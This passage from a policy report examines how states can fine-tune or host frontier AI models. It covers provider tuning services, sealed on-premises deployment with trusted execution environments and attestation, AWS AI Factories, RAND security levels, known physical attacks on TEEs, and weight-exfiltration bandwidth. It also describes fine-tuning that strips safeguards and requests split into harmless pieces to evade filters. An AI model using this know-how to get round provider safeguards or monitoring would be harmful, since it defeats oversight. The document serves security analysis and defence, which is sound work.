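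Microsoft is keeping some of these options open for longer. It will allow training on GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, and in May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private trial to a full service for approved customers. GPT-5 was the most capable OpenAI model that Microsoft offered for fine-tuning that month, but it dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut that version down on its own API on 11 December 2026.

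Google has been expanding its service. It made supervised tuning of several Gemini 3 models generally available on 19 October, and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after releasing the model. Since September, it has also offered a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning through its web console. However, the Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and its release notes mention no tuning for the four Gemini 4 models it launched in October and November.

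When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared eight developers in November 2025, Anthropic let customers fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, through Amazon's cloud. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had by then released the weights of their best models, so anyone with the hardware could fine-tune them without a service.

| Service | Models | Methods | Who can start a job |
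|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for images | Examples, preferences | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 and some open-weight models | Examples, preferences, reinforcement | Most customers; GPT-5 needs approval |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3 Flash models, up to 3.8 Flash | Examples; reinforcement in preview | Google Cloud customers |
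| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Examples | Amazon's cloud customers |

A recipient often has to choose between a tuned model and a frontier one. A ministry that wants to sort clinic reports may well find a tuned model from 2025 accurate enough, and cheaper. If a task needs the best reasoning available, the ministry would do better to use the newest model and work on its prompts.

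### Deeper training and portable results

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a finished model, but Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, lets customers start from partly trained checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models. Customers mix their own data with training data that Amazon has selected, because a model trained for a long time only on clinic reports, for example, can lose skills it had before. A state could use a service like this to train on a national archive or decades of court rulings, which is far more text than an ordinary fine-tuning job accepts. But the finished model runs on Amazon's cloud, so the state is no less dependent than it would be with an adapter.

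Tinker, a service that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab opened in October 2025, gives customers more freedom over the training method. Bucknall and Trager list a form of fine-tuning in which the user supplies the formula that measures the model's errors, which the large developers' standard services don't offer. On Tinker, customers write their own training procedure while the company runs the chips. Tinker also trains adapters, but for open-weight models, and customers can download the adapters.

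The adapter is useful here because the ministry can also download the base. It could tune a model on Tinker, install the adapter and the base on its own computers, and keep using them if Tinker closed its account. Other companies also sell tuning for open models, such as Fireworks, which supports families including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Gemma, GLM and Llama. The result is portable because the base model is open, and no service can offer the same for a closed model without handing over its weights. A recipient that wants to be able to leave a service therefore has to accept whatever gap there is between the best open model and the best closed one.

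### What OpenAI for Countries lets a state adapt

OpenAI also launched a programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 initiatives under way by June 2026. About half involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and six deal only with education.

Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to their languages, cultures and needs, in some cases using local data. Several agreements are meant to tailor ChatGPT-based tools to public services. Some countries will also get data centres that let them run the models and keep data within their borders. A country without much money may be able to contribute data instead, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language.

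Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the programme doesn't let a state inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI has said that it isn't trying to give countries a path to owning their models, and it argues that true independence in models is unrealistic for most countries. Even models running in a data centre on national soil still belong to OpenAI. The company can also change its plans unilaterally, as it did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

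"Adapt" can also mean fitting ChatGPT to a country without changing the model's weights, through local instructions, a library of national documents or a translated interface. The end of self-service tuning doesn't rule out fine-tuning under a government contract. A state that wants this should have the contract specify which model OpenAI will tune, how long it will run the tuned model, and whether it may use the state's data for anything else.

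### How providers protect the safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Providers respond by restricting who can tune which models and by checking the training data beforehand and the tuned model afterwards.

Offering only older or smaller models for fine-tuning limits the damage if other safeguards fail. Someone who defeats the safeguards of GPT-4.1 gets only that model's abilities, not those of the newest model. Providers may also have commercial reasons for the restriction, but it limits harm without anyone having to detect misuse. It also prevents legitimate users from customising the best models. Approving customers one by one, as Microsoft does for GPT-5, reduces that problem. A health ministry would presumably pass such a review, though the provider sets the criteria and can change them.

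Screening and testing can also obstruct legitimate work, which often involves unpleasant material. One of OpenAI's 13 categories covers "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which many clinic reports contain. Others cover self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data. A police force that wants a model to distinguish threats from idle abuse has to train it on examples of threats.

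OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass thresholds or say how often harmless models fail. Even if the test for each category wrongly failed only one harmless model in 100, about 12% of harmless models would fail at least one test, assuming the errors were independent. The customer would then have to change the data, train again and wait for another set of tests.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more thorough check in one experiment, published in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). They gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after tuning, and had it rate the risk of each fine-tuning job. They chose harmful jobs that basic screening of the data could not detect. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the agent caught 56% of the harmful ones.

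That is better than catching none, but the agent would still be awkward to use. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful. The agent would catch about six, miss four and flag about 100 harmless jobs, so people would have to review more than 100 jobs to find the six. The 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because the experiment used only five harmless models. A ministry with unusual data in a language that few reviewers read might do worse than the average customer.

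Providers can keep monitoring how a tuned model is used after it is deployed. In November 2026 Google Cloud began accepting an anonymous label for each end user in requests to Gemini, so that it can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against a customer's whole project. That would help a ministry with thousands of staff, where one person's violation could otherwise get the service suspended for everyone. Google would also learn more about how each member of staff uses the model.

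Some public bodies need weaker restrictions for good reasons, such as a national cybersecurity agency that has to study working attacks. Providers increasingly meet this need by making a special version themselves. Google offers Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a variant for defensive security work, to approved organisations. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts the default limits on dual-use security work for verified organisations on several Claude models, and has been available in preview on Google's cloud since September. The agency gets a more permissive model than fine-tuning is likely to produce, and the provider decides which limits to lift.

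## How can a model run in the recipient's building without the recipient getting its weights?

In a sealed on-premises deployment, the provider sends the model to the health ministry, instead of the ministry sending its clinic reports to the provider. The ministry's building then contains a complete copy of the weights, and the provider has to stop the ministry from reading it.

Encrypting the weights protects them only until the model runs. A computer runs a model by multiplying the user's data by the weights, and it normally needs both in readable form to do so. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes them as too immature for AI on this scale. The guide relies instead on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip designed to stop the machine's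 owner from reading its contents.

### Memory that the administrator can't read

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory, because the operating system manages the memory of every program. The administrator can copy that memory, or pause a program and inspect it. In a trusted execution environment, the hardware blocks even the operating system from reading the protected memory and disables the debugging tools. The hardware can also issue a signed report of the software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation.

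Intel and AMD build such environments into their main processors, but large AI models run mostly on separate accelerators, such as Nvidia's. Some accelerators, including the H100, have their own protected area and receive the weights in encrypted form. Engineers have to connect other accelerators to the main processor's protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second design is not fully secure, because the weights move from one chip to the other unencrypted.

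A 200-gigabyte model needs at least three H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the links between them also need protection. The guide treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover those links.

### From an encrypted file to the first answer

Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic guide describe much the same procedure. For the ministry, it would work like this:

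1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends the 200-gigabyte file to the ministry. The key that unlocks it is typically 32 bytes long and stays with a key service. The ministry can store the file and copy it as often as it likes, but can't run it.
2. The ministry starts the inference program inside the trusted execution environment. As the machine starts up, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and of the software beneath it. Changing a single character of the program would change the fingerprint.
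3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. The chip produces a report that contains the fingerprints and the public key, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
5. The program sends the report to the key service. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. In Nvidia's design, the verifier can pass part of this work to online services run by Nvidia or Intel.
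6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the public key from the report and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

Without the fresh pair of keys in step 3, the ministry could record the report from one honest start-up, send it again later from a different machine and collect the weight key there. The fresh keys prevent this because only the original protected program can decrypt the reply to a reused report.

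The ministry can use the same report to protect its own data. Its software checks the report, then uses the public key in it to encrypt each clinic report, so that only the program inside the protected memory can read the data. Nvidia combines both protections in a reference architecture, a published blueprint for developers who want to place proprietary models in customers' buildings. The developer keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. Nvidia contrasts this with an API, which protects the developer's weights but not the customer's privacy, and with open weights, which protect the customer's privacy but not the weights.

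Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that a system may have either of the two protections without the other. For example, a deployment could hide the weights from everyone but still let the company that runs the servers read every clinic report. A recipient should therefore ask about each protection separately.

### What the provider and the recipient can check

The provider can use the chip's report to check that the hardware is genuine and running the approved program, but not to find out where the chip is or who is using the model. Under Nvidia's blueprint, the provider also doesn't see the questions or answers, so it can't monitor use as it can with an API.

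Some safeguards still work when the model runs in the recipient's building. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a recipient that can't alter the weights can't undo that training. The provider could also build a filter into the sealed program, and the fingerprint would reveal any attempt to remove it. But someone might ask for a dangerous procedure in fifty harmless-looking pieces over several weeks. An API provider might notice the pattern, but in a sealed deployment only the recipient could, by keeping and reviewing logs.

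A fingerprint shows the recipient that the program is the same one as before, which is only reassuring if someone has read the source code and found nothing that leaks data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the parties to be able to audit the code. The ministry can read the code for itself if it is open, but has to rely on the model's owner and the server operator if only they share it.

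Whoever turns the source code into a working program could still secretly add code to it. The guide's main remedy is a reproducible build, which produces a bit-for-bit identical file whoever carries it out. The ministry's engineers build the program from the published code and compare their file with the provider's. If the two match, the ministry doesn't need to trust whoever built the provider's file. A ministry without such engineers could pay an outside laboratory to do this.

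Auditing the program reveals little about the model, because the program is a general-purpose loader that could run many different models, and the weights stay secret. To confirm that the version it tested in spring was still running in autumn, a ministry would also need a fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint would show whether the weights had changed, but not what the model had learned in training. A defence ministry worried that a foreign model might give it subtly bad advice would still have to test the model's behaviour from outside, as it would with an API.

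### Who has to be trusted

The provider no longer needs to trust the owner of the building, but both sides have to trust the chip maker. If the signing key built into a chip leaked, anyone who had it could forge the chip's reports and get a key service to send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. (Whether a determined state could defeat the hardware itself is a separate question.) Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a state that wants less exposure to the United States still relies on American companies to vouch for the machine.

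The list of approved fingerprints matters just as much, because whoever maintains it decides which software can obtain the weights and read the ministry's data. A careless or coerced maintainer could approve a program that secretly copies out the weights or the data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, under the model owner's account. However, a thief who took over that account could give himself permission to decrypt the weights by editing one policy. Running the key service on the model owner's own machine removes this risk, but the owner then has to build it well and secure its connection to the outside. The third option is to run the key service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build, partly because some of these environments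 have no permanent storage. According to the guide, a RAND report on securing weights effectively requires this third option for models that must withstand theft by capable states. A dangerous model that a provider places in a government building would presumably be one of them.

If the key service is on the provider's premises abroad, the ministry needs a connection and the provider's consent whenever it restarts the model. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until the system needs a key. That makes theft harder, but after a power cut the clinics might have to wait for someone at the provider to reconnect the service.

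Sealing doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running. Nvidia excludes this from its protections because whoever operates the servers can shut the program down or refuse to start it.

### Who runs the machines

Companies use the word "sovereign" for systems that put a recipient in very different positions. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers by who operates them and whether they connect to the company's wider network.

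In the first tier, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds technical controls over data. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep the encryption keys for their data outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time. These keys protect the recipient's data from the cloud company, unlike the key in a sealed deployment, which protects the provider's weights from the recipient.

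In the second tier, a local company runs the cloud using American technology. In France, S3NS, which is controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture between French telecoms and IT firms, uses Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud, the country's highest security qualification for cloud services. This arrangement is meant to put data under European law and out of reach of American demands. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud employs only EU residents and is separate from the company's global network, but AWS still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower.

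The third tier consists of disconnected clouds, which cleared local staff manage inside secure facilities. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main users.

These tiers don't depend on where the machines are, and a cloud in any tier could host a sealed model or only open ones. When the hardware is in the recipient's building, who operates it changes what the provider must rely on to protect its weights.

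| Who runs the hardware on the recipient's site | Link to the outside | What protects the weights | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider or its cloud partner | Permanent | The provider's own staff and the sealed chips | Data can stay in the building |
| A local company | Usually permanent | The sealed chips and a contract | The operator also answers to local law |
| The recipient or cleared local staff | None | The sealed chips, with a key service on site | The model also keeps running if the provider cuts the line |

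A local operator protects the recipient's data more than its access to models. If S3NS offered a sealed American model, French law would govern the people running the servers, but the American developer would still decide whether to release the key and send new versions. An order like the one in June would apply equally to models in Paris and Virginia.

### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

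In December 2025, AWS began selling AI Factories, which are private sections of its cloud built in customers' own data centres. AWS (2025) offered them to governments and companies for building AI applications and for training and running models on their own data.

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that AWS added Claude on 2 December 2026, so customers could have it running in their own data centres for the first time. According to its product page, AWS offers OpenAI's models on the same terms, with all inference inside the customer's building, but the page doesn't list which ones. Customers reach both through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives programs access to many companies' models.

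*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists the Claude models on offer as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in a limited number of regions. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* reports that, as of 3 December, AWS had not published a list of countries or a price. A government that buys an AI Factory to run Fable should therefore make sure the contract names Fable.

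The customer provides the space, electricity and cooling. AWS installs everything else, including its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's, and allows only its own staff to operate the system. A government can negotiate rules on the nationality or security clearance of the staff who work on its site. It can also share one AI Factory among several agencies while keeping their work separate. Installation takes about three to six months from the day the customer hands over a finished data centre. A ministry that still has to find enough electricity would wait longer.

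Each AI Factory stays connected to a parent region, one of the clusters of data centres from which AWS serves the public. Cloud engineers separate the data plane, which carries questions, answers and training data, from the control plane, which carries instructions such as starting a server or authorising a user. The data plane stays inside the building unless the customer chooses to use a service in the parent region, such as ordinary AWS storage. The control plane extends outside the building, because administrators manage the AI Factory through the parent region's console and network addresses. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) points out that the service is therefore not entirely independent of the public cloud.

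The clinic reports never have to cross that link, but instructions that could stop the model do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say an operator can use a typical cloud's control plane to shut services down, duplicate them or change their security settings. According to *Claude on-premises* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run the system with no outside connection. If an AI Factory in Ankara had been running Fable when the June order arrived, AWS could presumably have switched the model off remotely.

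AWS protects the system with Nitro v7, the latest version of its security hardware. The company promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning its staff have no technical means of logging in to the servers or reading their memory. The promise covers both Trainium and Nvidia chips. Anthropic can't see customers' data either. AWS says it also meets the security requirements Anthropic set for running Claude outside AWS's own buildings.

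KIberblick found no independent audit of the promise. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in 2025 that an outside party had checked the restrictions on staff access in an earlier version of Nitro. That is some evidence that AWS builds such controls competently, though a customer would want a new audit for new hardware. AWS also has more roles here than any one company has in Nvidia's blueprint. It operates the servers, designs the security hardware and, in some installations, makes the AI chips. A recipient therefore has fewer companies to deal with, but also fewer independent checks.

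Amazon names three organisations that are "looking to bring" Claude on-premises: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology firm Forlex and Brazil's state-controlled energy company Petrobras. Wheatley reported that Akbank was already using it, which is a stronger claim than Amazon's. Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia, appears to be the largest customer for AI Factories overall. Amazon has described plans for an "AI Zone" there with up to 150,000 AI chips.

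None of these customers has yet shown what happens to on-premises Claude during a long network failure or a dispute between governments. They say they want it mostly because of concerns about where data may be processed and who can see it, and the design addresses those concerns well. KIberblick concludes that the offer doesn't help a customer whose supplier is no longer willing or allowed to continue, and recommends open models to anyone who takes that danger seriously. It also notes that the American CLOUD Act can require US companies to hand over data they control, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic has explained how the law applies to data AWS says it can't read.

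### Models with no connection at all

An order to cut off access should not stop a disconnected model, because it runs without an outside connection. Meinhardt and colleagues classify Google Distributed Cloud, Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud and the AWS Top Secret Regions as disconnected systems. The Malaysian company DNeX operates such systems with Google's technology, and AWS runs infrastructure for British intelligence agencies.

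Google has offered its Gemini models for Google Distributed Cloud since 2025, using the protected areas of Nvidia's chips. This is probably the closest commercial match to a sealed frontier model that works without the provider. Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud also runs in the customer's own facility. An open-weight model is simple to install on such a system because the recipient may read the weights anyway, but a closed model would need the full attestation and key-release procedure.

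When the site has no connection, the chip can't send its report to an online service run by Nvidia or Intel, and the program can't get the key from a service abroad. The verifier and the key service both have to be in the building, with their own protection, and someone has to carry in new lists of approved software. The provider can no longer refuse a key unless it set an expiry date beforehand. It also can't see what the recipient does with the model, or fix a newly discovered jailbreak, until someone arrives with an update.

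A recipient that runs its systems independently will often have outdated models. Frontier developers release new ones every few months, so a site that installs one update a year would spend most of its time behind ordinary API customers. The recipient also needs its own trained staff to keep the machines working. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. Many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because so much of their technology comes from American cloud companies.

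In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at Los Alamos and the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it.

Venado shows that a leading developer will put a closed model on a computer it doesn't own. But at Los Alamos, OpenAI could rely on American law and on staff the US government had already vetted, which it couldn't do with a foreign ministry. A foreign government that cited Los Alamos as a precedent would probably be told that the laboratory is part of the same state that regulates OpenAI.

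### What the recipient can change

Recipients can still adapt a sealed model with their own instructions, document libraries and software, without access to the weights. At launch, AI Factory customers can also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. All of this also works on a system disconnected from the internet, provided the tools themselves don't need a connection.

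Hosting a model on site doesn't by itself let the recipient change its weights. AWS advertises AI Factories for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, and customers can build and train their own models there using its SageMaker service, but it has announced only inference for Claude and OpenAI's models. OpenAI for Countries doesn't let participating countries change the underlying models either, and Los Alamos can't alter a model more easily just because it runs on the laboratory's own computer. On Google's and Microsoft's disconnected clouds, customers can freely retrain an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides what anyone may do to it.

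Sealed fine-tuning is possible in principle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention it as a use of the same technology but leave it outside their design. The ministry would encrypt its examples for the protected program, which would train an adapter alongside the weights and keep both inside. The ministry's examples would stay private, unlike the training files it uploads to a fine-tuning service today.

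A training program would be harder to audit than an inference program, however. An inference program only needs to send out answers, so auditors can treat any other output as suspicious. A training program that let the ministry take its adapter away would have to send out large files of numbers calculated using the secret weights, and someone would have to check that those files didn't reveal too much about the weights. If the adapter stayed inside, the ministry could use it only for as long as it could use the base model. The ministry might also want to keep the adapter secret from the provider, since it would hold traces of medical records. The protected program would then contain two owners' secrets, and each owner would want a say in when it could start.

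Research on the model's internals is harder still. A trusted execution environment disables the tools researchers use to pause a model and examine its calculations. The provider could add an approved function that reports measurements, but the recipient would see only those the provider had agreed to include. A state that wants its AI safety institute to study a model closely would do better to send researchers to the developer or use an open-weight model.

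The chips' signed reports could be more useful to a state that had accepted a training cap. Each report identifies the program a chip is running, so inspectors could confirm that a declared cluster was running an approved inference program without seeing any clinic reports. This would answer one objection to the continuous monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty, that it exposes a state's confidential work. It would not reveal undeclared chips, which send no reports. An AI Factory as AWS now sells it would not satisfy inspectors either, because customers can train models on the same chips that run Claude, and AWS promises that it can't see what they are doing.

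## Would the seal hold against a state that owns the building?

A trusted execution environment keeps out an administrator who controls a machine's software. But the health ministry's government also owns the building, employs the guards and can hand the machine to a national laboratory for a year without telling anyone. The companies that make today's chips don't promise to keep weights secret from an attacker like that.

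### What the chip makers promise

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and someone inside the chip maker or its supply chain. The last kind includes anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier. Trusted execution environments are meant to stop other customers and administrators, but their makers explicitly exclude physical attackers and compromised suppliers from the threats they cover. A host government can get physical access to the server at any time, and a large one may also be able to coerce a supplier.

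ANSSI doubts that the technology can stop even a hostile administrator who makes targeted attacks, because researchers have regularly bypassed these protections over the past ten years. It advises users who don't trust their host to move to one they do trust, or to buy their own hardware and guard it. That is good advice for a ministry protecting clinic reports, but a provider protecting its weights can't follow it, because a sealed deployment deliberately puts the hardware in somebody else's building.

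Nvidia promises slightly more. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company covers "basic" physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, but not "sophisticated" ones. The paper doesn't define the boundary exactly, though an attack by a national laboratory would presumably count as sophisticated. It also reports that when several chips share a model, the older Hopper chips pass data between them unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips encrypt it, so a provider whose model is too big for one chip has good reason to insist on Blackwell.

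Companies fill the gap by choosing a host they trust, usually a large cloud company with guards. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that remote users who don't know who operates a machine can't judge the risk of a physical attack. In the ministry's case, the provider knows who the host is, but the host is the party the seal has to keep out.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

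In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access could compromise encrypted data on current Intel and AMD servers while they were running. The same researchers and an independent group had already done something similar on an older generation of servers.

According to SecurityWeek, the attack also undermined the signed reports from Nvidia's AI chips, because those reports depend on the protected area of an Intel or AMD processor. This is particularly serious for a provider, whose key service relies on those reports to decide whether to release the key to the weights.

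AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their products are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company therefore plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change the company's position. Neither company had broken a promise, but a provider that took "confidential computing" to mean protection from a host government would have been mistaken.

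AMD did fix a later flaw, although it considered that one out of scope too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how the flaw might let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security component. AMD began shipping updates in November 2025, nine months before it announced the flaw. A provider can require such fixes by having its key service refuse any machine whose report shows old firmware, but this doesn't help with a weakness that no update can repair.

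These were university researchers, who publish their results, whereas a state could spend far more and would keep its results secret. But the researchers were testing the protections of particular chips, and taking a complete frontier model from a cluster of many chips would probably be harder. It is hard to tell from public evidence how much harder. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) consulted 32 experts, who agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do.

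### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each would probably stop, and suggests minimum measures for each level. Most of these measures depend on someone at the site doing their job honestly. The last column of the table applies them to a sealed model in a foreign government's building.

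| Level | Whom it would probably stop | One of the measures | If the host is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive files | The host keeps the log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, and a record of visitors | The guards work for the host |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Searches for intruders and hidden devices | The host does the searching |
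| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Works only if the host can't remove it |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | One-way data links and very restricted entry | The host decides who enters |

RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights secretly. It warns that companies will find protecting the weights significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A provider that puts sealed models in government buildings abroad faces that harder problem in each host country.

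Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a trusted execution environment that resists physical attack. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from what their chips are meant to withstand. Ordinary chips therefore can't reach SL4 without physical protection from the building, which the host owns. For SL5, RAND also recommends employing experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, which a provider could do at home.

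Work on the highest level, SL5, has advanced since 2024. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states, so even this level is no guarantee. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. These sites would have one-way data links, software that rarely changes, and components mathematically verified to behave as specified. RAND thinks such a site could be built today with proven technology, and recommends the design for national security and emergency services. But the design depends on restricting physical access to the machines, so it would suit a site controlled by the provider much better than the ministry's basement.

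### How slowly can a model leak?

A model's size gives it some protection against theft over a network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that weights can fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and they are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. The SL4 limit on outgoing data makes use of this.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 × 10¹² bits in total. Sending them at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

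The ministry's answers have to leave through the same link, but text needs little bandwidth. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so at 1 megabit a second the link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, about 600 people can use the model at once.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send the weights | Answers at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | About 600,000 |
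| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | About 600 |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | About 6 |

A limit of 1 megabit a second would suit a department that works with text but irritate one that wants images, since a one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to send and delay everyone else's answers.

Ninety-three days gives the provider time to notice a leak if someone is watching the link. By then, the developer may also have replaced the stolen model with a newer one. A thief who used only 1% of the link to avoid attention would need 25 years. But it is easy to set the limit too high. Many models still work well with half a byte per weight, which would cut the 93 days to 46. If the government had ten sealed copies of the same model, each with its own link, each link could carry out a tenth of the weights in about nine days. The provider therefore has to set one combined limit for all the copies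 in a country.

The same equipment could help enforce a training cap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Each group could send out text answers but couldn't usefully join other groups in a larger training run. Inspectors could check the arrangement without reading the code running on the chips.

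None of this stops anyone from carrying the weights out of the building. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and moving it across town in an hour transfers data at 2.2 gigabits a second. The limit applies to data sent over a cable, but a host with physical possession can take the whole machine to a laboratory.

In the usual procedure, however, the ministry already has the encrypted file of weights and lacks only the key. The key is 32 bytes, which a 1-megabit link carries in about a quarter of a millisecond. The slow link is therefore useful only if the provider also keeps the encrypted file from the host, for instance by delivering it on drives locked inside the same enclosure as the chips.

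### Enclosures, inspectors and neutral ground

A tamper-evident seal shows that somebody has opened the box. It works well for things that take a long time to misuse. If an inspector checks the seals once a month, the provider will learn of a break-in about two weeks late on average, and by then the host may have copied the weights many times.

A tamper-responding enclosure acts automatically when it detects interference. The one Scher and Thiergart describe destroys the chip. In 2024 they thought one version of such a device could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. The draft treaty that Scher co-wrote a year later allowed two to five years.

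The ministry may not want a foreign device in its data centre that can destroy the machines its clinics depend on. An earthquake, a power failure or a clumsy technician could set it off. A milder design would erase only the keys, so after a false alarm the ministry would need new keys rather than new chips. But the provider would have to supply those keys, and it might delay if it was in a dispute with the ministry.

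Inspectors can do some of what the hardware can't. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access for inspectors can often replace technology that isn't ready, and that counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately. Permanent staff from the provider or an international body would make a secret attack much riskier for the host, but they couldn't stop an open one. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and expelled the inspectors a few days later. Other governments knew at once, and North Korea still needed months to turn the spent fuel there into plutonium for weapons. A government that seized a sealed model might also need months in the laboratory to get readable weights, but once it had them, nobody could take them back.

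The remaining option is to put the machines in a building that neither side controls. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that all the states involved have checked, which could run computations without revealing any state's secrets. Its main purpose would be to verify treaties, but it could also run a sealed model.

Hosting in a neutral state would send the ministry's clinic reports abroad and make the ministry depend on an international cable and a third government. A treaty can reduce the legal part of the risk. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre, on premises with protection like that of an embassy. The provider would exchange a host that wants the weights for one that probably cares more about its reputation. The neutral state would still have physical possession,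 so both sides would need to choose it carefully.

### Privacy and misuse

A perfect seal would hide the ministry's clinic reports from the provider, but it would also hide misuse. A government could use the model to look for weaknesses in a neighbour's power grid, and the provider would probably first learn of it from the neighbour. Lutnick cited fear of this kind of use as the reason for the June order.

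Harack and colleagues expect misuse to remain the main obstacle to sharing AI resources between states, because a recipient can't easily prove that it isn't using the resources against the sender. They think tools for checking this without seeing confidential data will help only slightly in the next few years.

A sealed model is also easier to imitate because its provider can't see how it is used. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing a model, and from SL3 upwards it wants providers to watch for suspicious queries and limit how many each user can make. Even over a 1-megabit-per-second link, a sealed model could send an imitator a billion tokens of training text in about nine hours, which an API provider could notice in its logs.

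A dangerous request can be split into harmless-looking pieces, so a filter inside the seal would have to keep a record of earlier requests to catch it. But the ministry controls the power switch and could erase that record by restarting the machine, unless the program saved a copy that the ministry couldn't alter or replace with an older one.

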